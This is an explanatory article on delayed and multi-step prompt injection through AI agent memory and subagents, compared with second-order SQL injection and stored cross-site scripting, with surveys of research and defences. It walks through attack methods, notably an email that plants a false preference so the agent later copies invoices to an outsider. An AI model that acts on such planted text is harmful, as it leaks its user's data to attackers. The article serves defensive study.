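# Multi-step and delayed prompt injection through AI agent workflows and memory

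## Agents, untrusted text and dangerous actions

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. Someone with no authority over the system writes text that reaches the model's input, and the system acts on it as though the owner had written it. If the software only answers questions, the damage is a wrong or slanted answer. An AI agent can also send mail, pay bills, change files and run programs, so injected text can cause financial loss or expose secrets.

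In the simplest case, the agent reads hostile text and takes a harmful action moments later. In a multi-step or delayed injection, the agent may summarise the text in one task, save it in memory or pass it to another agent, and the harmful action may follow weeks later, when nobody is looking at the original message. The older web security term for this pattern is second-order or stored injection, in which a program saves hostile text that does harm only when the program reads it back.

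### The agent loop

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop" in *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software around the model builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final reply or a tool call, which is a request to run an operation such as listing files or fetching a web page. The software runs the operation, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, and one request can take hundreds of rounds.

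A model's context is everything it receives in a given round. In Codex, the software resends the conversation so far each round, including tool results. The context window is the maximum combined length of input and output, measured in tokens (the short chunks into which software splits text for a model). When a long conversation reaches this limit, the usual remedy is compaction, in which the software replaces the conversation with something shorter. Early versions of Codex used a summary written by the model. A sentence from a web page can therefore remain in the summary after the page itself is gone from the context, and the summary may not mention where the sentence came from.

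Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one step of the loop as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t).$$

The model $f$ samples the action $a_t$ given the user's prompt $p$, the trajectory $\mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}$ (every earlier action and its result) and the memory $M_t$. An outsider's text can appear in the memory or in the trajectory as the result of a tool call. Most of the security problems arise because the formula has no separate input for text that the model should read but never obey.

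A session is a stretch of work that begins with a fresh context. A memory store holds whatever should survive from one session to the next; it can be as plain as a file of notes. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks through agent memory, describe the traffic with two operations. For session number $n$,

$$c_n = \rho(M_{n-1}, x_n), \qquad M_n = U(M_{n-1}, \tau_n).$$

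Before the session, the retrieval step $\rho$ uses the user's request $x_n$ to select records $c_n$ from the memory left by the last session, and the software adds them to the request. After the session, the update step $U$ uses the transcript $\tau_n$ to revise the memory. Some memory systems extract facts and others merge or link records, so $U$ can involve a lot of rewriting. The transcript includes tool results, so if the agent opened an email, the email's text is part of the input to $U$.

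Agents can also divide work. An orchestrator agent plans a job and gives parts of it to subagents, each with its own context and often its own tools. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's description of its Research feature, in which a lead agent plans the search and creates subagents that look for information in parallel. According to Anthropic, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000. Engineers like this because it keeps the lead agent's context clean. It also has a security benefit, because the lead agent never reads a hostile page that a subagent opens. But the lead agent cannot tell which sentence of the summary came from that page unless the subagent recorded it.

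### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing. Siu and colleagues describe a customer who tries to persuade a company's service agent to reveal pricing rules, against the company's standing instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the system and writes something that the system will later read. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV that causes the recruiter's model to approve the application.

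Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) named and described indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They pointed out that once an application fetches web pages or emails for a model, anyone who can write a page or send an email can prompt the model remotely. Most people had previously assumed that the person misusing a model would be the one typing the prompts. They built mock applications with search, mail and memory tools, and tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, with text hidden from the user in a web page. The hidden text steered the model, usually for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat at the time cut off users who typed certain forbidden prompts, but it did not block the same kind of prompt when it came from a web page.

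Siu and colleagues define indirect injection by two conditions: an input from an unauthenticated source worked as an instruction, and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The second condition excludes outside instructions that the user wants the agent to follow. In their example, an agent cooks from an online recipe and sets the temperature it gives, as the user wanted, even though a stranger wrote the recipe. Both conditions are hard to check by machine. Checking the first requires knowing which part of the context caused an action, which Siu and colleagues call an open problem in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models.

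### Why a model has no dependable mark for "data"

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, who works on platform security at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes prompt injection to how language models process text. In SQL, the standard language for database queries, a programmer can mark a string as a value, and the database engine will never run it as a command. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. That process doesn't distinguish instructions from data, though developers can add such a distinction on top of it.

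Developers try to separate instructions from untrusted text. Codex assigns every item in the prompt a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of authority). Other developers mark outside text with delimiters or add a warning. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes all of these as useful practices that don't create a hard security boundary, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes most current ways of separating instructions from data as best-effort heuristics.

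Role labels are weak because a passage's style can outweigh its label, and outsiders control the style of what they write. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured this effect in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in five different role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. Since the wording was the same each time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags and 83% with all tags removed. When the entire conversation was tagged as user text, they still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

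Perhaps the distinction between instructions and data belongs deeper in the model. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) builds it into the embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. The method rotates the embedding of each data token by a fixed 90 degrees, so the same word is represented differently in an email and in a command from the first layer on. Averaged over several models, the share of successful injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on a harder one. This is a real gain, but still some way short of what a database engine guarantees. Someone must also decide beforehand which text counts as data, which is easy for an email but harder for a saved preference, because a preference is supposed to steer the agent.

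The newest models resist prompt injection far better than those of 2023. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and that 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts on a more general test. An earlier Claude model had an attack success rate of about 1% in Anthropic's own browser tests, which the company still called a meaningful risk.

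### Sources, sinks and the flow graph

If nobody can guarantee what a model will do with a stranger's text, it makes sense to ask where that text can go. A source is a place where text written by outsiders can enter the system, such as an email or a web page. Siu and colleagues use the word more broadly, for anything that produces information, including the user. A sink, or dangerous action, is an operation that can do harm if outsiders influence it, such as sending mail, making a payment or running code. A multi-step path is a route from a source to a sink through at least one intermediate task, store or agent.

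A flow graph shows all this in one picture. Its nodes are the sources, model calls, stores, agents and sinks of a system, and an edge means that information can pass from one node to another. Siu and colleagues also define a graph, but theirs records who is permitted to access or influence what. The flow graph records what can happen, whether or not anyone meant to allow it. An engineer can draw it without knowing which words in the context caused which action. However, an edge shows only possible influence, so a harmless newsletter and a hostile email can follow the same edges.

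### The invoice example

Yang and colleagues sketch a simple example of the problem, and later sections use a slightly fuller version of it. A small firm uses an agent for its office mail. On a Monday, the user asks the agent to summarize the inbox. One message, from an outsider, falsely states that the user has a standing preference for also sending outgoing invoices to a certain address, which belongs to the outsider. The agent writes the summary and takes no other action. After the session, the memory system saves the false preference alongside some real ones.

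Three weeks later the user asks the agent to send a customer the October invoice. The session starts with a fresh context that doesn't include the email. Retrieval looks for records about invoices, finds the saved preference and adds it to the request. The agent sends the invoice to both the customer and the stranger, and it will do the same next month.

The flow graph has these nodes:

- Email: the outsider's message (source)
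- Session 1: the model calls that summarise the inbox
- Memory: the agent's saved preferences (persistent store, meaning anything that keeps data after a session ends)
- User: the person who asks for the invoice to go out
- Accounts: the folder that holds the invoices
- Session 2: the model calls that prepare the invoice mail
- Send mail: the tool that sends messages (sink)

And these edges:

1. Email → Session 1: the mail tool returns the text of the message.
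2. Session 1 → Memory: the update step saves a preference.
3. Memory → Session 2: retrieval adds the preference to the new context.
4. User → Session 2: the user makes the request.
5. Accounts → Session 2: a file tool returns the invoice.
6. Session 2 → Send mail: the agent calls the tool with two recipients.
7. Session 1 → Send mail: the agent had this tool on the Monday as well, and did not use it.

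The attack runs along edges 1, 2, 3 and 6, each of which does something the user wants. If edge 2 or edge 3 were cut, the agent would lose the user's real preferences along with the false one. The final action is also nearly right, since the user did ask for the invoice to be sent and only the second recipient is wrong. Someone who looked only at Session 2 would see an agent following what its memory lists as the user's own preference.

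### How delayed injection differs from its neighbours

An injection that acts immediately would take edges 1 and 7. The agent would read the email on the Monday and send an invoice in the same session, with the hostile message still in its context. As Yang and colleagues note, the outsider might get one invoice this way without memory, but the false preference, once stored in memory, can apply to every later invoice. They therefore score the session in which the email arrives separately from later sessions, where the email's text can act only through memory.

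Greshake and colleagues had already shown the delayed form on a small scale in 2023. They gave a chat application running on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, a simple store for notes and exposed it to an injection that made it save part of the injection there. After a reset, the application behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the last conversation, which reactivated the injection. The payload was harmless and only made the application talk like a pirate.

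Delayed injection differs from training-data poisoning, which also lies dormant and acts later but targets the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. A person who poisons training data has to get material into the training process before the model is finished. Siu and colleagues leave such attacks out of their framework for this reason. In the invoice example, the weights never change. The outsider needs only the firm's email address, and other customers of the same model are unaffected because the false preference sits in one firm's memory store. The firm can delete the record without retraining the model, though it may have to find more than one, because later sessions in Yang and colleagues' experiments sometimes wrote the planted text into new records.

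## Second-order SQL injection and stored cross-site scripting

Web programmers were dealing with stored injection long before language models had memory. Their cases are easier to study than the invoice example because database engines and browsers follow fixed rules, so a researcher can check whether an outsider's text changed how the software behaved.

Most web applications query their databases in SQL. An application is open to SQL injection when it builds a query by pasting in a visitor's text. A quotation mark in that text can end a value early, and the database engine then reads the rest as part of the command. *Automatic Creation of SQL Injection and Cross-Site Scripting Attacks* (Kieżun, Guo and colleagues, 2009) reports this mistake in the login query of webchess, an online chess program. The mistake let a visitor retrieve information about every player without entering a password.

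Cross-site scripting (XSS) is the same mistake with a web page in place of a query. The application pastes a visitor's text into the page, and a victim's browser runs it as a script. The script has the victim's access to the site, so it can, for instance, steal the cookie that keeps the victim logged in. In the first-order form, the hostile text sits in a link and the application copies it into the page it returns, so the attacker has to get each victim to click the link. In stored XSS, the attacker posts the text once, the application saves it, and it runs in the browser of everyone who later opens the page. Kieżun and colleagues consider stored XSS much more damaging, because the attacker doesn't have to trick anyone and one script can reach many people.

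### Two flows joined by a store

Dahse and Holz (2014), in *Static Detection of Second-Order Vulnerabilities in Web Applications*, introduced the first automated method for finding second-order vulnerabilities by static analysis, which examines source code without running it. They define such a vulnerability by two data flows, one from a source to a persistent store and one from that store to a sink. The two flows can be in different files and run months apart. In the invoice example, edges 1 and 2 form the flow into the store, and edges 3 and 6 form the flow out of it.

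One of their examples is a page where visitors enter a name and a comment. The program cleans the comment, so that browsers display any script in it as plain text, but it does not clean the name. The database saves both without trouble. When another page later prints the comments with their authors' names, a script in the name field runs in every reader's browser.

Their other example ends in SQL injection. The program saves the visitor's user name in the session, a record of values that a program on a web server keeps for one visitor between page requests. Later it pastes the saved name into a query that writes a log entry. Saving the name did no harm because nothing interprets it as SQL while it is in the session. The line that builds the logging query doesn't refer to a form or a web address, so a reviewer who reads only that line sees a program using its own data, just as Session 2 of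 the invoice example looks harmless on its own.

In both examples the write is harmless. Dahse and Holz use the term "multi-step exploit" for a related case in which the write itself is unsafe. For example, if the query that saves a comment is open to SQL injection, an attacker might use it to fill database columns that no form was meant to fill, and then attack a page that trusts those columns. The term is narrower than "multi-step path", which also covers cases where the write is harmless. A programmer can stop a multi-step exploit by fixing the write, but in the ordinary second-order case the write may have no flaw to fix.

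*TaintRadar* (Rizk, Ben Hmida and Eshete, 2026) describes a blog form that takes a user number, a title and a comment. The program converts the number to an integer, cleans the title for use in HTML and leaves the comment unchanged. The comment can cause SQL injection in the query that saves it and cross-site scripting on the page that displays it. The title is safe to display but can still cause SQL injection, because HTML cleaning does not protect the query. A single "clean" or "tainted" label would therefore be wrong for the title in one of the two places. Rizk and colleagues compute a separate label for each type of vulnerability.

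### What to assume about stored data

Taint analysis is the usual way to look for these flaws. It labels data from a source as tainted, follows it through the program, and warns if it reaches a sink without suitable sanitization. This works reasonably well within one page request. It fails when data passes through the database, because one script writes a row, another reads it, and no line of code connects them.

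The analyst then has to assume something about the data that comes out of the database. According to Kieżun and colleagues, some earlier tools treated all of it as tainted, which can produce false warnings, and others treated all of it as safe, which can miss real attacks. For example, a shop's database holds both the owner's product descriptions and customers' delivery addresses. The first kind of tool raises a false warning for every page that prints a product description, while the second misses a script in a delivery address. The first problem also occurs with agents, where it is called label creep.

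Dahse and Holz put off the decision until they have seen the whole program:

1. The tool follows data from every source. When an outsider's text reaches a write, the tool records where it goes, such as a particular column of a particular table.
2. When data from a store reaches a sink, the tool cannot yet tell whether an outsider could have put it there, because the relevant write may be in a file it has not analysed. It keeps a provisional report.
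3. At the end, the tool compares the provisional reports with the recorded writes. It confirms a report if an outsider can write to the place in question and the text is still dangerous for that sink.

In terms of the flow graph, the tool splits the database into many small stores and draws an edge through one only where a write and a read meet. Rizk and colleagues give an explicit rule for such edges. If a write $q_1$ touches the columns $C_1$ of table $t_1$, and a read $q_2$ touches the columns $C_2$ of table $t_2$, they add an edge from $q_1$ to $q_2$ when

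$$t_1 = t_2, \qquad C_1 \cap C_2 \neq \varnothing, \qquad q_1 \text{ and } q_2 \text{ are both unsafe.}$$

A write is unsafe if it puts unsanitized outside text into a text column. A read is unsafe if it returns a text column unchanged, and safe if it returns only numbers, dates or values such as row counts. The rule is slightly crude, because two queries that share only a numeric column still get an edge if each also handles some other column unsafely.

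Dahse and Holz found 159 second-order vulnerabilities in six popular web applications, including HotCRP and OpenConf, which academics use to manage conference submissions. They also analysed applications from earlier studies and found several critical vulnerabilities that those studies had missed. Their tool covered session data as well as databases, which the logging example requires.

Later researchers have criticised the method for both false alarms and missed vulnerabilities. *Chainsaw* (Alhuzali, Eshete and colleagues, 2016) attributes a high rate of false alarms to the method's path-insensitive analysis, which does not track which conditions hold along a given route through the code. It can therefore report a flow that an earlier check makes impossible. *STaint* (Ji, Cao and He, 2025) attributes the misses to the tool recognising only the database functions built into PHP, the programming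 language of these applications. Many programmers wrap those in functions of their own.

Matching by table and column does not remove the noise either. When Rizk and colleagues switched on their database edges, the number of candidate XSS paths rose from 11 to 384 in a small membership application and from 137 to 4,373 in a student portal. These counts include false alarms and count the same vulnerability many times. In a blood bank application, one real and previously unknown stored XSS vulnerability accounted for 36 paths, covering six form fields. The tool found no path to that vulnerability without the database edges.

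Surprisingly for a 2026 tool, *TaintRadar* also does not track second-order SQL injection, although it uses its database edges for every other type of vulnerability it covers. If an application saves a hostile user name in a table and later inserts it into another query, the tool does not connect the two steps. All 27 new SQL injection vulnerabilities that Rizk and colleagues report are first-order.

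### Saving the label with the data

An analyst can avoid guessing which write feeds which read by running the program and storing the label next to the data. Kieżun and colleagues did this in Ardilla, a testing tool for PHP applications. They gave every database column a twin that holds taint, and the tool rewrites each query on the fly so that it saves or fetches the taint along with the value. In a small message board, the table might look like this after one visitor has posted:

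| Message | Topic | Taint of message | Taint of topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test message | 1 | none | none |
| Hello | 2 | from the field "msg" | from the field "topicid" |

The test message came with the installation, so it is untainted. "Hello" came from a visitor and is still tainted when a later request reads it back. Both messages are in the same column, so a rule based on table and column would have to treat them alike.

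To look for stored XSS, Ardilla runs the program twice on the same database. The first run simulates an attacker submitting input, and the second simulates a victim who only opens a page. If a value from the first run reaches the victim's page, Ardilla repeats both runs with known test strings in place of the harmless value. It reports an attack only if the victim's page then contains an additional script or, in a more lenient mode, certain other new HTML elements. Ardilla needs the repeated runs because a taint label shows where a value came from but not whether the program would have rejected a hostile one.

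Ardilla found 68 previously unknown vulnerabilities in five open-source applications: 23 SQL injection, 33 first-order XSS and 12 stored XSS. Kieżun and colleagues inspected the reports by hand and found no false alarms among the stored XSS cases. They did not look for second-order SQL injection, although their database could in principle have carried the taint information needed to detect it.

Testing a program by running it reveals flaws only in the code that runs. Ardilla's input generator handled one script at a time and could not simulate a visit that spans several pages. On average, it reached less than half the lines of code. On every program except webchess, it stopped within two minutes, though it was allowed thirty, because it could not find a way to cover more. It covered only 14% of a larger forum program. Ardilla raised almost no false alarms, but it could still have missed many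 vulnerabilities in the code it never ran.

### Attacks that need several requests

In some attacks, whether the attacker can reach the sink also depends on what the database contains. Alhuzali and colleagues illustrate this with a chatroom application. One page contains a vulnerable query that looks up a category, but the page runs it only if the visitor has already entered a room and the database lists that room with access level 1. The attacker must therefore first choose a room on another page or, if no suitable room exists, create one on a third page. A tool that tests each page separately would not reach the vulnerable query.

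Chainsaw, the tool they built for such cases, first examines each page on its own for inputs that would exploit a sink there, assuming for the time being that the session holds whatever values the attack requires. It then maps the links, forms and redirects between pages and looks for a sequence that leads to the vulnerable one. For each promising sequence, it combines the constraints along the way into one logical formula, including the conditions in the code, the effects of cleaning functions and the types of the database columns. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, then tries to find inputs for every page in the sequence. If the attack depends on a database record that doesn't exist, Chainsaw can also work out which request would create it.

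Alhuzali and colleagues sent the resulting concrete requests to working copies of nine PHP applications and confirmed by hand that each had its intended effect, so their figures contain no false positives. They obtained 199 working exploits, 30 of them second-order (13 SQL injection and 17 stored XSS). The longest sequences ran through five pages.

In schoolmate, a school administration program, Chainsaw found a stored XSS exploit that takes only two steps. An attacker first adds a script to the school's site text through a page that doesn't require a login. The login page then prints that text without sanitizing it, so the script runs for everyone who visits the page.

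This precision takes a lot of computing time. For WeBid, an auction program of about 65,000 lines, the analysis took ten hours before the solver started and almost six more hours after that. Using information about column types reduced the number of sinks in WeBid that Chainsaw listed as candidates for SQL injection from 99 to 40, because columns that accept only certain values cannot store arbitrary input.

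In the five applications that both teams tested, Ardilla found 12 stored XSS vulnerabilities and Chainsaw found 13 exploits, but their results differed by application. Chainsaw found three in webchess and two in faqforge, a document management program, while Ardilla found none in either. Ardilla found more in the other three applications. A clean result from either tool is therefore not good evidence that an application is safe.

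The disagreement over faqforge may be partly about who is trusted. Kieżun and colleagues checked it by hand and concluded that stored XSS was impossible because only an administrator can write to its database. Alhuzali and colleagues assume a working installation with suitable login credentials. If they counted the administrator as a possible attacker, both results could be right. Analysts have to decide who counts as an attacker before they begin, and tracing the data more carefully won't correct a bad choice.

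The definition of "second-order" also varies. In myBloggie, a blogging program, Chainsaw exploits a page that adds users. The page sanitizes the new user's name for HTML but not for SQL, and the attack starts by injecting SQL into the query that saves the name. Alhuzali and colleagues call this second-order SQL injection, but Dahse and Holz's distinction would class it as a multi-step exploit because the write is unsafe. Alhuzali and colleagues report seven second-order exploits in myBloggie and Dahse and Holz report five vulnerabilities, but little can be concluded from the difference.

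### Finding the reads and writes

A static analysis tool can connect a database write to a read only if it recognises both. Recognising them was easier when programmers wrote their SQL out in full. In Corebos, a customer management application that Ji and colleagues use as an example, one line copies a visitor's text into the `first_name` field of a user object, and a later line calls `save` on that object. Neither line contains any SQL, but the call writes the name to a database table. A page for deleting users later reads the table and prints the name.

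Splendor, a 2023 tool for finding stored XSS, misses this case. It treats the functions that a program calls most often as likely database functions, and `save` is not among the top three in Corebos. Even if it were, Splendor would not identify the table or operation, because it looks for words typical of SQL and the call contains none.

A person reading the code could easily guess what `save` does, so a language model may be able to as well. In *STaint*, Ji and colleagues first run ordinary taint analysis forward from the sources and backward from the sinks, which produces many unconnected half-paths. They then give GPT-4 the source code and comments of the functions on those half-paths, and it classifies each function as a database read, a write, both or neither. For each database call, GPT-4 also receives a list of the application's tables and columns and identifies the ones the call touches.

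Conventional code then matches writes with reads. A read often fetches a whole row in which only one column is hostile, so the tool marks just that column as tainted and reruns the taint analysis to see whether it reaches the sink. Finally, GPT-4 checks the completed path for cleaning functions that the application's programmers wrote, and it can search the code for more context. In one case it correctly dismissed an alarm after finding a function that removed everything except letters, digits and dashes.

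Across ten applications, *STaint* reported 56 real second-order paths and 8 false ones. Seven of the real paths were new, and developers had confirmed four of those by publication. On the five applications that also have Splendor results, *STaint* found 45 real paths to Splendor's 20, with six false alarms each. Much of that lead comes from the online shop osCommerce, where *STaint* found 25 paths and Splendor found 7. *STaint* still found more on the other four applications, 20 to 13.

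Nobody has a complete list of the vulnerabilities in these programs, so the share that *STaint* missed is unknown. If GPT-4 fails to recognize a write function early on, the analysis omits every path through that function, and the final report doesn't show the omission. The opposite mistake produces an alarm that a person can check. One of the eight false alarms involved user names that the application cut to five characters before printing them, too few for a working script.

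The method also needs the database's structure, but only about 30% of applications come with a file that defines it. For the rest, someone has to install the application, run it and copy the structure out by hand.

### Repair at the point of use

The programmer who repairs a sink can ignore the data's history altogether. For SQL the standard repair is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the values separately. GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) gives this example:

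`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?`

The question mark is a placeholder. The program supplies the user name separately, after the structure of the command is fixed, so the database engine only compares the name with other names, whatever it contains. Language models provide no equivalent guarantee that text supplied as data won't be treated as instructions.

A placeholder in Dahse and Holz's logging query would make the database treat a hostile user name as text, whether the name came directly from a form or had long been stored in a session or database. The placeholder has to be in the logging query itself. Using one only when first saving the name doesn't protect later queries, because the database stores the text exactly as the visitor typed it. Programmers can easily make this mistake because data from their own database feels trustworthy.

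Some parts of a query cannot be parameterised, as GitHub notes. A placeholder can usually stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column. If a visitor can choose which column to sort a list by, the program should check the choice against a fixed list of permitted columns.

Parameterised queries do not prevent stored XSS. They stop a hostile script from altering the database query but store it unchanged, so it is still there when a page prints it. The fix is output encoding, which replaces characters with a special meaning in HTML with codes that the browser displays as ordinary characters. OWASP's *C4* (2018), a guideline from a non-profit organisation that publishes security advice for developers, places this step just before the text goes into the page.

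Text should be encoded when it is displayed because the right encoding depends on where it appears, which may not be settled when the program saves it. Text between two paragraph tags needs one encoding, and text inside an HTML attribute, a script or a web address needs another. A quotation mark is harmless in a paragraph, but inside an attribute it can end the value, just as it can in SQL. If the program encodes the text for HTML before saving it, the codes may later appear in a plain-text email, where they make no sense. In Dahse and Holz's comment page, encoding both fields on display would have prevented the attack even though the programmer forgot to clean the name on input.

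Output encoding is a less complete defence against XSS than parameterised queries are against SQL injection. OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* now states that no single technique will solve XSS and recommends a combination, although an older version said that a few simple rules could "completely defend" against it. Even the older version had separate rules for DOM-based XSS, in which a script already on the page inserts the hostile text inside the browser. Encoding on the server may then come too early, because the script still handles the text before it reaches the sink.

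## What carries over from web applications to language models

Web programmers learned four lessons from stored injection. An attacker can store text now that does damage later, a check on incoming text can't cover every later use of it, programmers trust their own database too much, and the fix belongs where the program uses the data. The first three lessons apply to agents too. The fix is much harder to copy, because a language model has nothing like SQL's grammar.

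### Delay, entry checks and trust

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, describe an attack they call cross-session stored prompt injection, modelled on stored XSS. Their attacker can use only the ordinary ways into a system, such as an email or a web page, and doesn't need to know what the victim will later ask for. The outsider in the invoice example, who sends one message on a Monday and does nothing more, is in this position.

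The delay before a stored injection takes effect is less predictable in agents than on the web. A browser runs a stored script whenever someone opens the page, but an agent may never retrieve a saved memory. Some agents load certain files into every session, while others search their stored memories for ones that match the request. *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of the trade-offs of memory defences, points out that retrieval ranks memories by similarity and never checks whether they are trustworthy, so the search can return malicious ones.

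Filters on incoming text have the same problem as the blog program that cleaned a title for HTML and then put it into a query. *MemPoison* (2026), which tests such filters on agent memory, says that a check made when the system writes a record can use the record itself, the channel it came through and the memory so far. The check can't take into account later records that might combine with this one, or the task that will retrieve them. A web programmer can at least list the destinations and the characters that are dangerous in each. The false invoice preference contains no dangerous characters, and if the user had really expressed it, the system would be right to save it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) makes the more general point that agents store poisoned memories because they look like valid facts, policies or past experiences. Xie and colleagues tried four public injection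 detectors, which flagged at most 14.8% of hostile texts on entry and at most 36.2% when the texts came back.

Still, the mail tool can identify a message as external when it arrives, whereas three weeks later its origin may be unknown. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* therefore recommends separating external content from authenticated user input when the system selects what to save.

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested whether a memory's source affects agents' decisions. Five models decided access requests from a fictional employee, Alice, who had only a viewer's clearance. When the memory stated flatly that she was an administrator, every model had an unauthorised-grant rate of 81%. Attributing the claim to a user made a large difference for only one model. Weakening the claim to "probably" cut the rate to between 0 and 40%. At least in these small, constructed scenarios,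 the models responded to how certain the wording was.

A warning in the prompt doesn't reliably help. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), reminders to be careful with rules from outside sources reduced hostile writes to memory but gave little protection once a hostile rule was stored. Agents don't treat everything in memory equally, though. Xie and colleagues found that planted facts took effect far more often than planted preferences.

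A web application loses almost nothing by distrusting stored data, since it can display a visitor's name as plain text without changing the name, but an agent's memory is supposed to influence its decisions. When Kwon told the models not to trust their memory, they stopped granting access wrongly, but they also referred every request to a human when the memory was correct. All three models tested made every decision correctly when they could check the memory against a reliable staff directory.

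### What SQL's grammar provides

Parameterised queries rely on SQL having a grammar, which natural language lacks. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) list fixes for older vulnerabilities that confuse control with data, including SQL injection and XSS, but mark the entry for prompt injection as "open".

David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is dangerous because it can lead developers to expect a similar fix. David C instead compares it to the confused deputy problem, in which a privileged program is tricked into acting for a less privileged party. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable" one. Developers should therefore try to make attacks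 less likely and less damaging, mainly with ordinary code that limits what the system can do. A language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. In the invoice example, the agent would lose the mail tool on the Monday while it read the outsider's email. That cuts edge 7, which the attack doesn't use. Three weeks later the agent reads only the user's request, the invoice and its own memory, so it gets the mail tool back. The rule would stop the attack only if it counted saving a preference as a privilege, or if the system tracked the outsider's influence on the memory record.

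David C says only that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that a model cannot provide one internally. Suppose someone tries to tell from a model's internal representation of a piece of text whether it came from a trusted source, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. The lowest possible error rate is

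$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{trusted}}, P_{\text{untrusted}})\bigr).$$

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the best possible classifier mistakes one kind of text for the other 5% of the time. An ordinary model gives the word "send" the same embedding in a command as in an email, so the distributions overlap somewhat and the error cannot be zero.

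The proof is weaker than it sounds, partly because Pant and colleagues assume that the distributions overlap in the model's later layers, where the representation of a word also depends on the surrounding text. The argument about the first layer also doesn't apply to the rotation method of Zverev and colleagues, which gives data its own embeddings, although they tested it only on single exchanges. Finally, Pant and colleagues prove only that no such model can guarantee that rewording or re-encoding untrusted text without changing its meaning will never change a decision such as a tool call. Even a model with this guarantee could follow the false invoice preference, because that attack works through its plain meaning.

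The theorem does not apply to systems in which a separate mechanism decides on tool calls or memory writes, so a fix is still possible at the point where an agent uses stored text. The model first reads the text, a step that has no equivalent of a parameterised query. A tool then acts on the model's output, and ordinary code can inspect the call and refuse it.

That code's task is still harder than a database engine's. Parameterised queries stop data from becoming a command, but they don't guarantee that the data is true. If a customer's record contains a false delivery address, the database will return it. In the invoice example, the mail tool receives two well-formed addresses, and the check must determine whether the second one should be there.

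### StruQ and separate channels

Some researchers have tried to give models the missing separation between prompt and data. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) based *StruQ* on the prepared statement, another name for the parameterised query. An application supplies the prompt and the data as two separate inputs. A front end joins them with reserved separators and deletes anything in the data that imitates one. Chen and colleagues then trained models on examples, up to half of which had an extra instruction in the data that the correct answer ignored.

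They tried this on two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. Hand-written attacks, some of which had worked 96% of the time, now worked at most 2%, and the quality of ordinary answers barely changed. But two methods that automatically search for effective attack text still succeeded 9% and 58% of the time on Llama. Narisetty and colleagues cite later tests in which attackers who adapted to StruQ succeeded almost every time on one benchmark.

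StruQ combines two kinds of protection. The front end does something similar to escaping in SQL, so outsiders cannot forge the separators it removes. Whether the model respects the separators depends on its training, and delayed injections can expose gaps in this kind of training. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) tested SecAlign, a later defence that also relies on training. SecAlign stopped every immediate injection they tried, but 11.8% of the delayed ones took effect at a later turn of the conversation.

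Chen and colleagues didn't intend StruQ for open-ended chatbots, because users are unlikely to mark which parts of their messages are data. Saved preferences don't fit either StruQ's prompt channel or its data channel. The model should ignore even real preferences if they are sent as data, and it would also follow the false one if they are sent as part of the prompt.

### Prismata and the structure of web pages

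*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studies what it calls cross-site prompting, in which an attacker posts hostile text on a legitimate site, for instance in a product review, and a visitor's browser agent reads it. The defences against cross-site scripting (XSS) don't transfer, because the text contains no code for a sanitizer to remove. Nor does browser isolation solve the problem, since a browser can separate an advertisement from the rest of a page but not from the rest of a model's context.

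A web page does have a grammar, however. Its HTML forms a tree, in which a "Reviews" section contains the individual reviews, and the site's developer wrote most of the branches. Prismata sits between the browser and the agent and uses this tree. For each button, link or form field, it gives a language model only the user's task and the path from the top of the page down to that element, and the model decides whether the task requires that element. A hostile review elsewhere on the page can't influence this decision.

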